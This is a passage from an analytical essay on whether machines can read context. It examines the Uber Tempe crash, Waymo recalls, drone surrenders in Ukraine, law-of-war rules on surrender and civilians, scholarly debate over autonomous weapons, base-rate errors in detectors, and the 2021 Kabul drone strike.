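The program's label for the woman kept alternating for 1.1 seconds, in which time a person walking at 1.4 metres a second moves about a metre and a half. If the program had kept her earlier positions, it could have calculated that she was moving sideways, whatever label it gave her. Instead, it treated her as stationary again each time the label changed. "Bicycle" was nearly the right label, but it didn't help, because the program then assumed she would ride along the lane.

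The software planned, 1.5 seconds before impact, to steer around the pedestrian on the right, the direction she was walking. Three tenths of a second later, this manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency for the first time.

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, so they programmed it to wait one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. The car did not notify the operator when this delay began. The engineers also limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. If braking within that limit could not prevent a collision, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

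When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and moving at 19.3 metres a second. A rough stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which gives about 27 metres at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared. At 9 metres per second squared, roughly what police found the car could achieve on that road, the distance is about 21 metres, so the car might just have stopped in time if the brakes had worked at full force immediately. But another limit, on how quickly the braking could build up, meant that even 7 metres per second squared would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach. After the one-second wait there were 0.2 seconds left, and the car hit the woman at about 63 kilometres an hour.

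### The operator

The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

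The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to react in time to prevent the crash. The street lighting was good enough for a driver to see her. In a test four nights later, a police officer driving slowly could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away.

The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, among other factors. The company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one in autumn 2017, and its supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the operator-facing camera. According to research the board cites, people are very poor at monitoring an automated system for failures, especially when failures are rare. The board calls this automation complacency, which is closely related to automation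 bias. Human supervision can therefore become less dependable as the machine improves.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to a one-mile loop and 40 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 9 metres, a third of the distance the car in Tempe needed. Uber also went back to two people per car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

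### What was missing context and what was engineering

Some of the failure fits the ICRC's argument. Any adult driver knows that people often cross roads where there is no crossing and that a bicycle someone is pushing goes where that person walks, but the software used neither fact.

Uber's staff knew that people jaywalk, but the designers had not built this knowledge into the software. The company used motorised dummies to train its operators to look out for people crossing, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

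The other faults were ordinary engineering errors that can be recognised without a theory of understanding. A tracking program should keep an object's positions when its label changes. Uber designed the system to wait one second and not to brake hard if a collision was unavoidable. It also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because Uber and Volvo expected the two systems' radars to interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three.

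Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reached a similar conclusion on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The factory system either avoided the dummy or slowed the car considerably, so it would probably have saved the woman's life. It was a simpler system that only had to brake for a person in the way, without predicting whether a bicycle would follow its lane.

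Uber corrected its software's main faults within nine months. It then ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The engineers already knew what had gone wrong, so the result is little evidence of how the car would have handled the next situation they had not foreseen.

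The changing labels look like an error no human would make. An attentive driver might have needed a moment to recognize the bicycle, but would have seen that something was crossing the road. The result was more familiar than the error, since human drivers also kill people who cross roads at night.

### Cummings on skills, rules, knowledge and expertise

A year before the crash, Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot who has since proposed a way of certifying autonomous weapons, published a general account of which tasks machines can do. Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, extended a scheme that Jens Rasmussen had devised in 1983. Her version has four levels, with uncertainty rising from each to the next:

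- **Skill:** actions that become automatic with practice, such as adjusting an aircraft's controls to keep it steady.
- **Rules:** following a procedure, such as the checklist for a fire warning in the cockpit.
- **Knowledge:** using a mental model to predict what will happen when no procedure quite fits. Her example is the pilot who lost both engines over New York in 2009 and chose to land on the Hudson River.
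- **Expertise:** quick judgement and intuition where uncertainty is greatest, which she thought the release of weapons can require.

Cummings argued that computers can outperform people at some tasks on the first two levels, provided they have suitable sensors. She thought people were better when uncertainty is high, since it is then often unclear which rules apply. She called learning algorithms "brittle" because they may fail in situations only slightly different from their training data. She wrote that a drone could be sent to hit a fixed target on a military base, but could not establish from live images that it had found a particular person and would kill nobody else. She added that people also guess from incomplete information when they identify a target.

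The Tempe crash supports part of this account. Uber's software had rules for vehicles and bicycles that stay in their lanes, but no suitable rule for what the woman did. But braking for an obstacle within a second or two is a skill, and Volvo had already automated it. Uber made the task harder by designing the car to respond based on a prediction of what the woman intended. The level of a task therefore depends partly on how engineers set it up, and they can sometimes avoid the need for judgement by having the machine stop.

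### Driverless cars since then

Cummings considered driving much harder to automate than drone navigation, because cars meet more obstacles and have less reliable sensors. Alphabet's Waymo now runs driverless taxis. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, reported that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. Machines can evidently cope with more uncertainty than her account suggests, at least on the streets where Waymo has chosen to operate.

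Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. This is the company's own figure. A fair comparison has to use human drivers on similar streets and allow for minor crashes that people never report. Deaths are harder to compare than injuries because they are rare. In the United States, a little over one person dies on the road per 100 million miles driven, so driverless cars could cover 100 million miles without a death even if they were no safer than human drivers.

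The same cars have also made errors around school buses. In the United States, drivers must normally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such a bus, or began to, and then drove past it while the signals were still on. Waymo explained the error in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars also had instructions not to obstruct buses. After an update changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and move it on.

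A person who knows why the bus has stopped would expect it to stay there until the children are safe. The car's error is closer than the Tempe crash to what the ICRC means by a lack of context, because the car had detected the bus and responded to its signals but misjudged what the bus would do next. Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, so that waiting for the bus took priority. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

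In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, St-Pierre reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

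At least one of the later incidents involved a human mistake. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students, and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus, so people make this error too. The human check made things worse here because the assistant could set a waiting car in motion, not just veto a move.

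Other faults have since come to light. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo's May 2026 recall of software that could make a car slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes another recall in July, issued because cars could drive at speed through construction zones on freeways. In both cases the software could put a car in danger that most drivers would recognise.

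### Fewer injuries and stranger errors

If Waymo's figure is right, its cars injure one pedestrian over a distance in which human drivers injure twelve. That one injury might come from an error no sober driver would make, and anyone who watched a recording of it might conclude that the car was unfit for the road, even though eleven fewer people would have been injured. A machine that makes strange errors may therefore still be safer than a person, but people may not be able to foresee those errors, even if its average is good.

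Foreseeing a machine's errors matters for controlling it. A passenger or remote assistant who knows that tired drivers miss red lights can watch for that, but is unlikely to expect a car to stop correctly for a school bus and then set off again too soon. A soldier supervising a weapon has the same difficulty and less evidence to learn from, because no weapon has a peacetime record like Waymo's.

A car can often deal with uncertainty by waiting, and a weapon by holding its fire. The designers of the Tempe car delayed braking to avoid needless stops, and Waymo's cars left the school buses because they were instructed not to hold up that kind of traffic. Commanders would face similar pressure, since a weapon that holds its fire whenever a label changes will miss many of its targets.

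## A soldier surrendering to a drone

On 9 May 2023, near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine, a drone pilot set out to kill a Russian soldier but held his fire because of the man's hand gestures. The soldier, Ruslan Anitin, had managed a liquor store until the Russian army drafted him the previous September. Stephen Kalin and colleagues at the Wall Street Journal reviewed the drones' footage and spoke to both sides, and Low (2023) reposted their story as *The Reason A Russian Soldier Surrendered To A Ukrainian Drone*.

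Ukrainian drones and mortars had attacked the trench since the morning, and Anitin's two companions could no longer fight. At about five in the afternoon he stood up without his rifle and gestured to the drones to stop. He drew a finger across his neck and shook his head. He also crossed his arms above his head and clasped his hands. The pilots feared a trap, but officers watching on a screen a few miles away told them to try to take him alive. A pilot with the call sign Boxer, whose drone was already on its way with a grenade, dropped the grenade short of him.

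Anitin then proposed a code by gesture, and the pilots answered by moving a drone up and down for yes and left and right for no. Boxer wrote "Surrender follow the drone" in Russian on a ration packet, weighted it with dirt and dropped it. Anitin fetched the note and followed the drones through several trenches and along a road, while Russian artillery apparently fired at him. Near the Ukrainian position he knelt and took off his helmet and flak jacket to avoid alarming the soldiers there. They tied his hands and drove him away.

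The accounts differ on some details. The drone unit's commander told CNN that Anitin had thrown his gun aside and raised his hands (McCluskey, Dean and Voitovych, *Ukrainians were 'ready to eliminate' Russian soldier before dramatic surrender, commander says*). The Journal took the finger across the neck as a plea not to kill him. Business Insider, quoted in Boing Boing's *Amazing video of Russian soldier surrendering to drone in Ukraine* (2023), thought he meant that he would be killed if he fled, which is also plausible because a Russian fighter had warned him that anyone who retreated would be shot. Journalists with time to study the film therefore understood the same gesture differently, though on either reading he had stopped fighting.

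### Later surrenders

Other Russians have since surrendered to machines. In February 2025, nine laid down their arms to a drone with a loudspeaker. On 17 June, a pilot was about to hit a soldier with an attack drone when the man raised his hands, and the pilot escorted him to Ukrainian positions instead (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukrainian troops capture Russian soldier using FPV drone*, 2025). A month later, soldiers in a wrecked dugout in the Kharkiv region surrendered to an approaching ground robot because they expected it to explode, according to the brigade that sent it (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*, 2025).

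In April 2026, President Zelensky publicised as a historic first a surrender to robots that had apparently taken place in July 2025, according to Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026). Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* says the first was the surrender of three soldiers to a remotely piloted vehicle near Lyman in January 2026. Futurism's *Sir Render* reports that this vehicle can identify targets with AI, but a person was steering it.

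Charter 97's *Ukrainian Robots Take Russians Captive On Their Own* (2026) reports that one Ukrainian manufacturer of ground robots did not expect soldiers to surrender to its vehicles. A company that did not foresee surrenders is unlikely to have trained or tested its software on them.

People can misread such scenes as well. In early 2026 a Ukrainian corporal, named as Lietunov in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian soldier stumbled into a Russian dugout*, emerged from a Russian dugout with a prisoner. When he heard a Ukrainian drone, he hung up a sign with his call sign and brigade number, knelt and pointed to it. His own brigade took both men for Russians and sent a strike drone, which crashed. According to The Public's *A Ukrainian soldier survived in a Russian dugout and took a prisoner*, the brigade called off a second drone only after the commander had recognised Lietunov by checking his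 social media, which gave him information that was not in the video.

### What a machine would have had to infer

A weapon acting alone above Anitin's trench would have had to work out the following:

- He was a soldier, so an attack on him was lawful to begin with.
- He no longer held a weapon, although discarded ones lay around him.
- He was addressing the people behind the camera and not signalling to other Russians.
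- A finger across the neck, which can be a threat, was here a plea or an explanation.
- He was not setting a trap.
- When he left the trench and walked towards the Ukrainian lines, he was following the drone and not attacking.
- When he took cover or stopped to smoke, he had not changed his mind.

Seeing that a man has no rifle is perception, but most of the list concerns what Anitin wanted and believed. *MuMA-ToM* tests that kind of understanding in household scenes, and the best general-purpose model of 2024 did far worse on it than people.

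The pilots gave Anitin an instruction and watched whether he followed it, so they did not have to infer his intent from the picture alone. A machine could do some of this with a loudspeaker and a fixed procedure. It would then need to understand less, but it would still have to recognise that there was a reason to give the instruction.

### The legal tests

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on a person who is recognised as *hors de combat*, or who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. A person qualifies if he is in the enemy's power, if he clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or if wounds or sickness have left him unable to defend himself. He must also refrain from hostile acts and not try to escape.

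The words "should be recognized" mean that an attacker is not excused for failing to notice what a reasonable soldier in his place would have noticed. How this applies when nobody is watching is less clear. The test could depend on what the weapon's sensors picked up, or on what the person who launched it could have known. If only that person's knowledge counted, an army could reduce its duty to recognise surrender by switching off the video link, and the rule was surely not meant to allow that.

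No treaty lists the gestures that count as surrender. The ICRC mentions raised hands, discarded weapons and a white flag, but adds "or in any other suitable fashion". Even the white flag is ambiguous, since American military manuals treat it as a request to negotiate. Article 37 also prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to surrender, so the trap the pilots feared is a recognised war crime.

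Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to certain other groups of fighters, such as organised resistance movements. In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so a civilian may be a lawful target while planting a mine and protected again later that day.

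A stranger counts as a civilian until the attacker has good reason to think otherwise, but a known enemy soldier remains a lawful target until he clearly shows that he is surrendering. A weapon that cannot determine whether a man is a fighter must therefore not fire at him. If it has identified a fighter but cannot determine whether his gesture means surrender, the attack may be lawful, provided a reasonable observer would not have understood the gesture either.

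Human observers sometimes fail these tests. Earlier that day, shrapnel hit Anitin's friend Dmitri Ivanov in the back, and Ivanov shouted that he couldn't feel his legs. Moments later another explosion hit him while Ukrainian pilots watched from above. From the air he may have looked like a man taking cover, and he could still pull the pin of a grenade, which he used to kill himself.

A person can also understand a gesture and attack anyway. During the Iraq war, the crew of an American Apache helicopter reported that two insurgents had got out of their truck and wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that nobody could surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed both men, according to military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010. The crew had understood the men correctly, but the lawyer was wrong about the law, since nothing in the rule on surrender excludes aircraft.

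### Suchman's argument about rules

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), a briefing paper for a United Nations expert meeting, that machines cannot make such judgements about people. She had spent twenty years as a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center.

Her argument starts from how people follow rules. An order to attack only enemy fighters leaves the soldier to work out how to recognise one. This vagueness is useful because nobody can list in advance every situation a soldier will meet. But a machine's designers must state unambiguously the conditions under which it should act. For the principle of distinction, they would need a definition of a civilian that a program could apply, and the law doesn't supply one. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, she wrote, and Additional Protocol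 I defines civilians only by what they are not.

Suchman concluded that autonomous weapons that select human targets violate the law and should be prohibited. Her conclusion did not cover defences against incoming unmanned devices. She also thought that those who want to build such weapons should have to prove that the weapons can tell people apart, and that general claims about progress in AI were not enough.

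The roboticist Noel Sharkey, with whom Suchman has written, made the point about definitions earlier. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, quote three reasons from him: sensors may establish that something is a human but not much else, the law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, and the common sense the task requires is probably "computationally intractable". Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* likewise stated that fully autonomous weapons could not "sense or interpret the difference between soldiers and civilians".

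Of Sharkey's remarks, the one about sensors is the most outdated. Vision-language models can now describe a person's clothes, tools and posture from a clear picture, although the small classifier on a drone may not be able to.

### Systems that learn from examples

The argument about definitions assumes that designers must write down what the machine should look for. They must do so for a mine or a radar-guided gun, but a classifier learns from labelled examples. Classifiers have recognised cats for years, although nobody has a definition of a cat that works on pixels. The lack of a definition of a civilian therefore doesn't show that a machine cannot recognise one.

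Suchman anticipated this reply in a footnote, where she wrote that learning algorithms still depend on data in a specified format, whereas people can draw on anything that turns out to matter. This objection is weaker now that models accept almost any picture or text. But a drone's software still receives only what its sensors and data links deliver, and it would not have looked up Lietunov's social media unless someone had given it the means and a reason.

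The labels are a more serious obstacle. A person labelling a picture of a cat can see that it is a cat, but whether a man in a drone video belongs to an armed group often depends on facts outside the video. Someone has to establish those facts before the video is useful for training. If the analysts who label the videos tend to mistake men with farm tools for gunmen, the classifier will learn to treat farm tools as a sign of a fighter. It will still score well in testing if the same analysts labelled the test videos. Lawyers also disagree about which members of an armed group count as fighters, so the labels would reflect one side's view.

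Surrender is easier to label, because actors can stage it and a soldier's later conduct often shows what he meant. The difficulty is distribution shift, where real surrenders differ from the training examples. Actors who had read a military manual would drop their rifles and raise their hands. A classifier trained only on such clips might not recognise that a man who crosses his arms and clasps his hands is surrendering, much as the Squad X detector failed to recognise somersaulting Marines.

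Suchman also argued that, however their programs work, complex weapons with deadly effects cannot be put through the trials needed to show that they are reliable. In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Parnas distinguished between a program that meets its specification and one that can determine whether the specification fits the situation. Simulations can check a program against its specification, but only repeated trials in realistic conditions can show whether it is reliable in use.

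Nobody may test a weapon by letting it shoot at villagers, but an army can run the recognition software on video from ordinary piloted drones, with no weapon attached to its decisions, and record what it would have done. The results would be most informative about people whose status someone later established, such as prisoners. If a man walked out of the picture, the army might never learn whether the software had been right about him.

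### Why surrender is harder to recognise than a tank

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, treated recognising surrender as a separate problem from identifying the enemy. He accepted that machines could already distinguish tanks from civilian cars and might one day identify enemy soldiers. They would still have to notice that a soldier had dropped his weapon, left cover and put his hands up. Because the signals of surrender vary with the circumstances, a machine would have to interpret the soldier's intentions. Sparrow saw no reason in principle why a machine could not do this, but expected it to remain difficult for perhaps several decades.

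As an illustration, he suggested that a weapon might identify a soldier as any body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. Anitin would have stopped matching this target profile when he stood up without his rifle, even though the weapon would not have understood that he was surrendering. But he would still have matched it if he had laid the rifle at his feet or stood beside one of the discarded rifles, as would an unconscious man lying next to his weapon.

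Sparrow also considered four ways around the problem: asking a human controller for permission, restricting the targets or munitions, giving soldiers a beacon to signal surrender, and limiting the weapons to particular domains. He argued that none would work entirely. The beacon's weakness is that soldiers would need their own army to issue it, and Anitin's side had threatened to shoot him if he retreated.

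He argues that how much this failure matters depends on the time between launch and impact. A soldier has little chance to surrender to a missile that arrives within seconds, whoever controls it. A weapon that searches an area for hours gives many people time to surrender, and it would be hard to justify if it could not recognise that they were surrendering.

### The replies

In *Out of the Loop*, the military lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) had already answered Human Rights Watch. They argued that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if it could never be used lawfully. Iraq's Scud missiles in the Gulf War of 1990–91 were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city, so firing them at cities was illegal, but an army could lawfully fire them at troops in open desert. Similarly, a weapon completely unable to distinguish civilians from soldiers could lawfully attack a tank formation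 in a remote desert, or warships far from shipping routes. They added that the law should not demand more of autonomous weapons than of weapons with human operators. Enemies have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries, and they sometimes fool human soldiers.

This argument is a good answer to the claim that every autonomous weapon is illegal, and it does not require the machine to understand anything, because the user supplies the context by choosing the place. But it solves only the problem of civilians under Article 50. Soldiers in a desert can still surrender, so the problem of Article 41 remains. During the same Gulf War, American tanks with plough blades filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers, including some who had tried to surrender.

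Trabucco and Heller object that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier. They cite an estimate that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. In one case, American soldiers saw women cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where enemy forces had attacked before. The women were carrying the grass in their headscarves, so the soldiers mistook them for men, and they mistook the sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one and injured four, all between six and seventeen years old. In the Kabul drone strike of 2021, people also mistook civilians for a threat.

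Trabucco and Heller want researchers to list the steps a decision requires and measure soldiers and machines on each. With the women, an observer has to recognise civilian clothing, see no military insignia, identify the sickles, and understand that the women are cutting grass and not digging positions. They think machines will eventually do better than soldiers in some situations, because machines do not get tired, frightened or overloaded. They also cite an experiment in which people were more likely to see a gun in someone else's hand when they had the opportunity to use one themselves.

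Some of these advantages come from keeping the person out of danger, which remote piloting also does. Anitin posed no threat to Boxer, so Boxer could wait. The lawyers also expect machines not to assume that someone is hostile just because enemies are common in the area. That seems too optimistic, since vision-language models often describe what a scene usually contains instead of what is there, as they did with the pictures of a five-legged puma. If most people with long metal objects in the training videos were gunmen, the model might make the same mistake the soldiers made about the sickles.

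Trabucco and Heller argue that recognising surrender requires no sensitivity to context. They say the law protects those who *clearly* express an intention to surrender, so the machine need only recognise standard signs such as raised hands or a white flag. This may well be right about the first moment. A weapon that recognised raised hands would have spared Anitin if the commander's account is accurate. But Article 41 protects him afterwards only if he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. For much of the route his hands were down, and he ran, took cover in craters and approached enemy trenches. An observer had to connect these movements with the note to know that he was still surrendering. A second weapon that arrived halfway would also have needed to know what had happened earlier.

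*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they miss the subtle cues of surrender and civilian status. It presents them as a step towards less bloody warfare despite their "very real limitations". The comparison that Trabucco and Heller propose would do more to settle this dispute than further predictions would.

### Why a 95 percent detector can flag mostly civilians

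Trabucco and Heller mention a security system that is nearly 95 percent accurate at detecting weapons on people passing through a doorway. A similar figure for a weapon would mean little unless we also knew what share of the people it observes are fighters.

If a town quarter has 1,000 people, 20 of them fighters, a detector that finds 95 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilians will flag 19 fighters and 49 civilians. Only 28 percent of the people it flags will be fighters. It will still be right about 950 of the 1,000 people, though a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 980.

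The general formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

share of flagged people who are fighters = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the proportion of fighters in the population, s is the share of fighters the detector finds, and f is its false-alarm rate. The table gives the result for other values, with s always at 95 percent.

| Fighters among 1,000 people | False-alarm rate | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Fighters among those flagged |
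|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 20 | 1% | 19 | about 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 19 | about 1 | 95% |
| 500 | 5% | 475 | 25 | 95% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a third of the people flagged are civilians. To be as reliable in the town as the original detector is where half the people are fighters, a detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. A detector that passed its trials at the front could therefore be unusable a few kilometres behind it, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

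The treaty gives no percentage for the "doubt" that makes a person a civilian, but a person with a 28 percent chance of being a fighter is more likely a civilian than not. The flag could justify a closer look. If a person checked independently with the same error rates, they would confirm 18 of the 19 fighters and wrongly confirm two or three of the 49 civilians, raising the share of fighters among those confirmed to about 88 percent.

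The arithmetic is the same for a soldier, a dog or a metal detector, so none of this follows from a lack of understanding. A sensible soldier demands stronger evidence where fighters are rare, and designers can make a program do the same by giving it an estimate of p. The estimate may be wrong, and earlier attacks in an area can push it too high, as happened with the women and their sickles.

### Whether a machine can judge proportionality

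Suchman left proportionality aside because it presupposes that the attacker has already distinguished civilians from fighters. An attacker who relied on the detector in the town, for example, would count 49 civilians as fighters and so leave them out of the expected civilian harm.

The rule of proportionality weighs that harm against the expected military advantage. Machines can learn to predict the harm where people have recorded the results of earlier strikes, but the advantage depends on the commander's plan. For example, two soldiers might be firing a mortar from beside a house with five people in it. Destroying the mortar is worth a great deal if it is about to hit a bridge that 200 soldiers are crossing, and much less if the crossing ended an hour ago, even though the drone's picture is the same in both cases.

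A language model given the plan, the time and an estimate of who was in the house could produce a reasoned assessment, which might include considerations that a tired officer had missed. But somebody has to supply those facts and keep them up to date, and a small drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive an update when the crossing ends.

Deciding what is excessive would remain a problem even with better information. A prediction of three deaths can be checked against what happens, but no later event shows how many deaths the mortar was worth. Researchers can test whether a model gives consistent answers, responds sensibly when one fact changes and agrees with experienced commanders and lawyers. Agreement would show that the model imitates their judgement well, including any flaws in it. In 2015 Sparrow called machines' ability to make these assessments "highly controversial". Part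 of the controversy is about who ought to make them, which no test can settle.

### Surrender in the last seconds

Anitin survived because Boxer had a live picture, the authority to break off the attack and enough time to do so. The soldier who raised his hands in June 2025 depended on the same things, but there was less time. An attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 200 metres in about seven seconds. If jamming cuts the link in those seconds, a drone with target-tracking software will follow a man equally well whether he has his hands up or is holding a rifle. The ban the ICRC wants on autonomous weapons that target people would probably not cover such a drone, because its pilot selected the man.

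Designers could add a program that makes the drone veer away from raised hands. Suppose drones attack 1,000 soldiers, ten of whom are trying to surrender, and the program recognises 95 percent of surrenders but also wrongly detects one in 5 percent of the other cases. It would spare nine or ten of the surrendering soldiers and waste about 50 drones. Because these errors waste ammunition but harm no civilians, an army could tolerate far more of them than false alarms in the town. But enemy soldiers would soon learn to raise their hands at every drone and pick up their rifles once it had gone. The pilots who accepted Anitin's surrender guarded against this by staying with him until he reached their lines.

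## The 2021 drone strike in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, American forces followed a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul for eight hours, concluded that its driver was about to bomb the airport, and destroyed the car with a missile. They had as good a chance to hold their fire as the pilots above Anitin's trench. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children. CIVIC, an organisation that campaigns for civilians in conflict, gives the ages of the three youngest as two, three and three.

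The United States was evacuating people through the airport at the time. Three days earlier, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, had bombed one of its gates and killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. In a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021), General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, said his forces received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike. Some of the reports conflicted, but a white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly. On the morning of the 29th, he said, as many as six drones were watching a compound that the Americans believed ISIS-K planners were using, and a white Corolla stopped there at 8:52.

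### What the drones showed

McKenzie gave a timeline of the car's movements. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* compares the military's interpretation with what reporters from the New York Times and the Washington Post later found.

| Time | What the drones showed | How the Americans read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 am | Two men get out at the compound and receive a bag | Contact with ISIS-K, whose attack on 26 August had involved a computer bag | Ahmadi's boss handing over a laptop bag |
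| 9:35 am | The men enter a building in another compound | A stop on a suspect's route | The office of Ahmadi's aid organisation |
| 2:00 to 3:47 pm | Men load the boot | Explosives | Containers of water for Ahmadi's home, where the supply was erratic |
| 4:51 pm | The car backs into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport | A bomber within minutes of his target | Ahmadi coming home |
| Shortly afterwards | A man walks up to the car | A co-conspirator | Ahmadi's cousin, a former contractor for the US military |
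| 4:53 pm | The missile causes an unexpectedly large fireball | Explosives in the car | Most likely a propane tank behind it |

Coincidence also played a part. At about 11:20, just after the men had unloaded bags and jugs at the office, a report came in that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies.

It is still unclear whether the first compound had anything to do with ISIS-K. McKenzie was certain it did, because militants fired rockets at the airport from there the next day. Just Security cites later New York Times reporting that the military still did not know where the right building was. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the official review. He thought the intelligence had probably been sound, and that the mistake was connecting it with "that house and that car", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in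 Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*.

Said's team found that the video showed a child two minutes before the launch. Said told reporters that the operators "100% did not pick up on the child" (CBS News), and he thought that only someone looking for children would have. Nine seconds before the launch, two children and four adults were visible. CIA analysts elsewhere had seen signs of children, but their warning did not reach the operators in time. The Americans fired while the car was parked because they thought this would put fewer civilians at risk, but Ahmadi had just parked in his family's courtyard.

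### How weak evidence became near certainty

Following the suspect for longer, normally a sensible precaution, made the error in Kabul worse because the analysts interpreted each new observation in light of what they already believed. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary of Said's classified report, attributes the mistaken strike to this confirmation bias, execution errors and communication breakdowns.

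A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such an error grows. Suppose that after the stop at the compound there was a 1 percent chance that the Corolla carried a bomb, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that the analysts then made six observations, such as a bag changing hands, each 1.5 times as likely with a bomber as with an ordinary driver. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 six times gives about 11 to 99, or a probability of 10 percent. If the analysts instead thought each observation was five times as likely with a bomber, they would get odds of 15,625 to 99, or a probability of more than 99 percent.

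The real observations were also not independent, because once the analysts took the containers for explosives, anyone who helped load them looked like an accomplice. The make of car meant little, because the Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan. The Intercept (2021) described the evidence behind such strikes as often "razor thin".

The analysts understood what bombs, couriers and safe houses are, and this knowledge helped them construct a convincing story. A simple classifier might have correctly labelled the water containers as containers, because only someone with a theory about Ahmadi's purpose would see explosives in them. The analysts lacked information. They did not know that one of his stops was an aid office or that his home was short of water. One of his colleagues could have quickly explained everything he did that day.

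Defina wrote that machines can make mistakes that a human never would. The Kabul strike does not refute her, since the analysts correctly recognised the Corolla as a car. But they misjudged its driver's purpose after watching him for eight hours, which is the kind of error the ICRC expects from a machine that cannot interpret context.

### What might have prevented the strike

People chose the target, watched it and decided to fire, so the strike had all the human control at the moment of attack that critics of autonomous weapons ask for. The most promising safeguards would have operated before that moment, or from outside the group that made the decision.

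One safeguard is a list of places that must not be attacked. The operators did not know about the aid office, so either it was missing from such a list or nobody had given them the list. Just Security points out that a similar failure contributed to the American attack on a hospital in Afghanistan six years earlier, which killed more than forty people. Another safeguard is a "red team", a group whose job is to argue that the target is innocent. Said recommended a procedure to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing and better checks for civilians.

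The supporting analysts could reach the strike cell, the group in Qatar that ran the operation, only by secure chat. A direct voice link might have helped, but an official told reporters that better communication might have raised more doubts and still may not have prevented the strike (NZ Herald).

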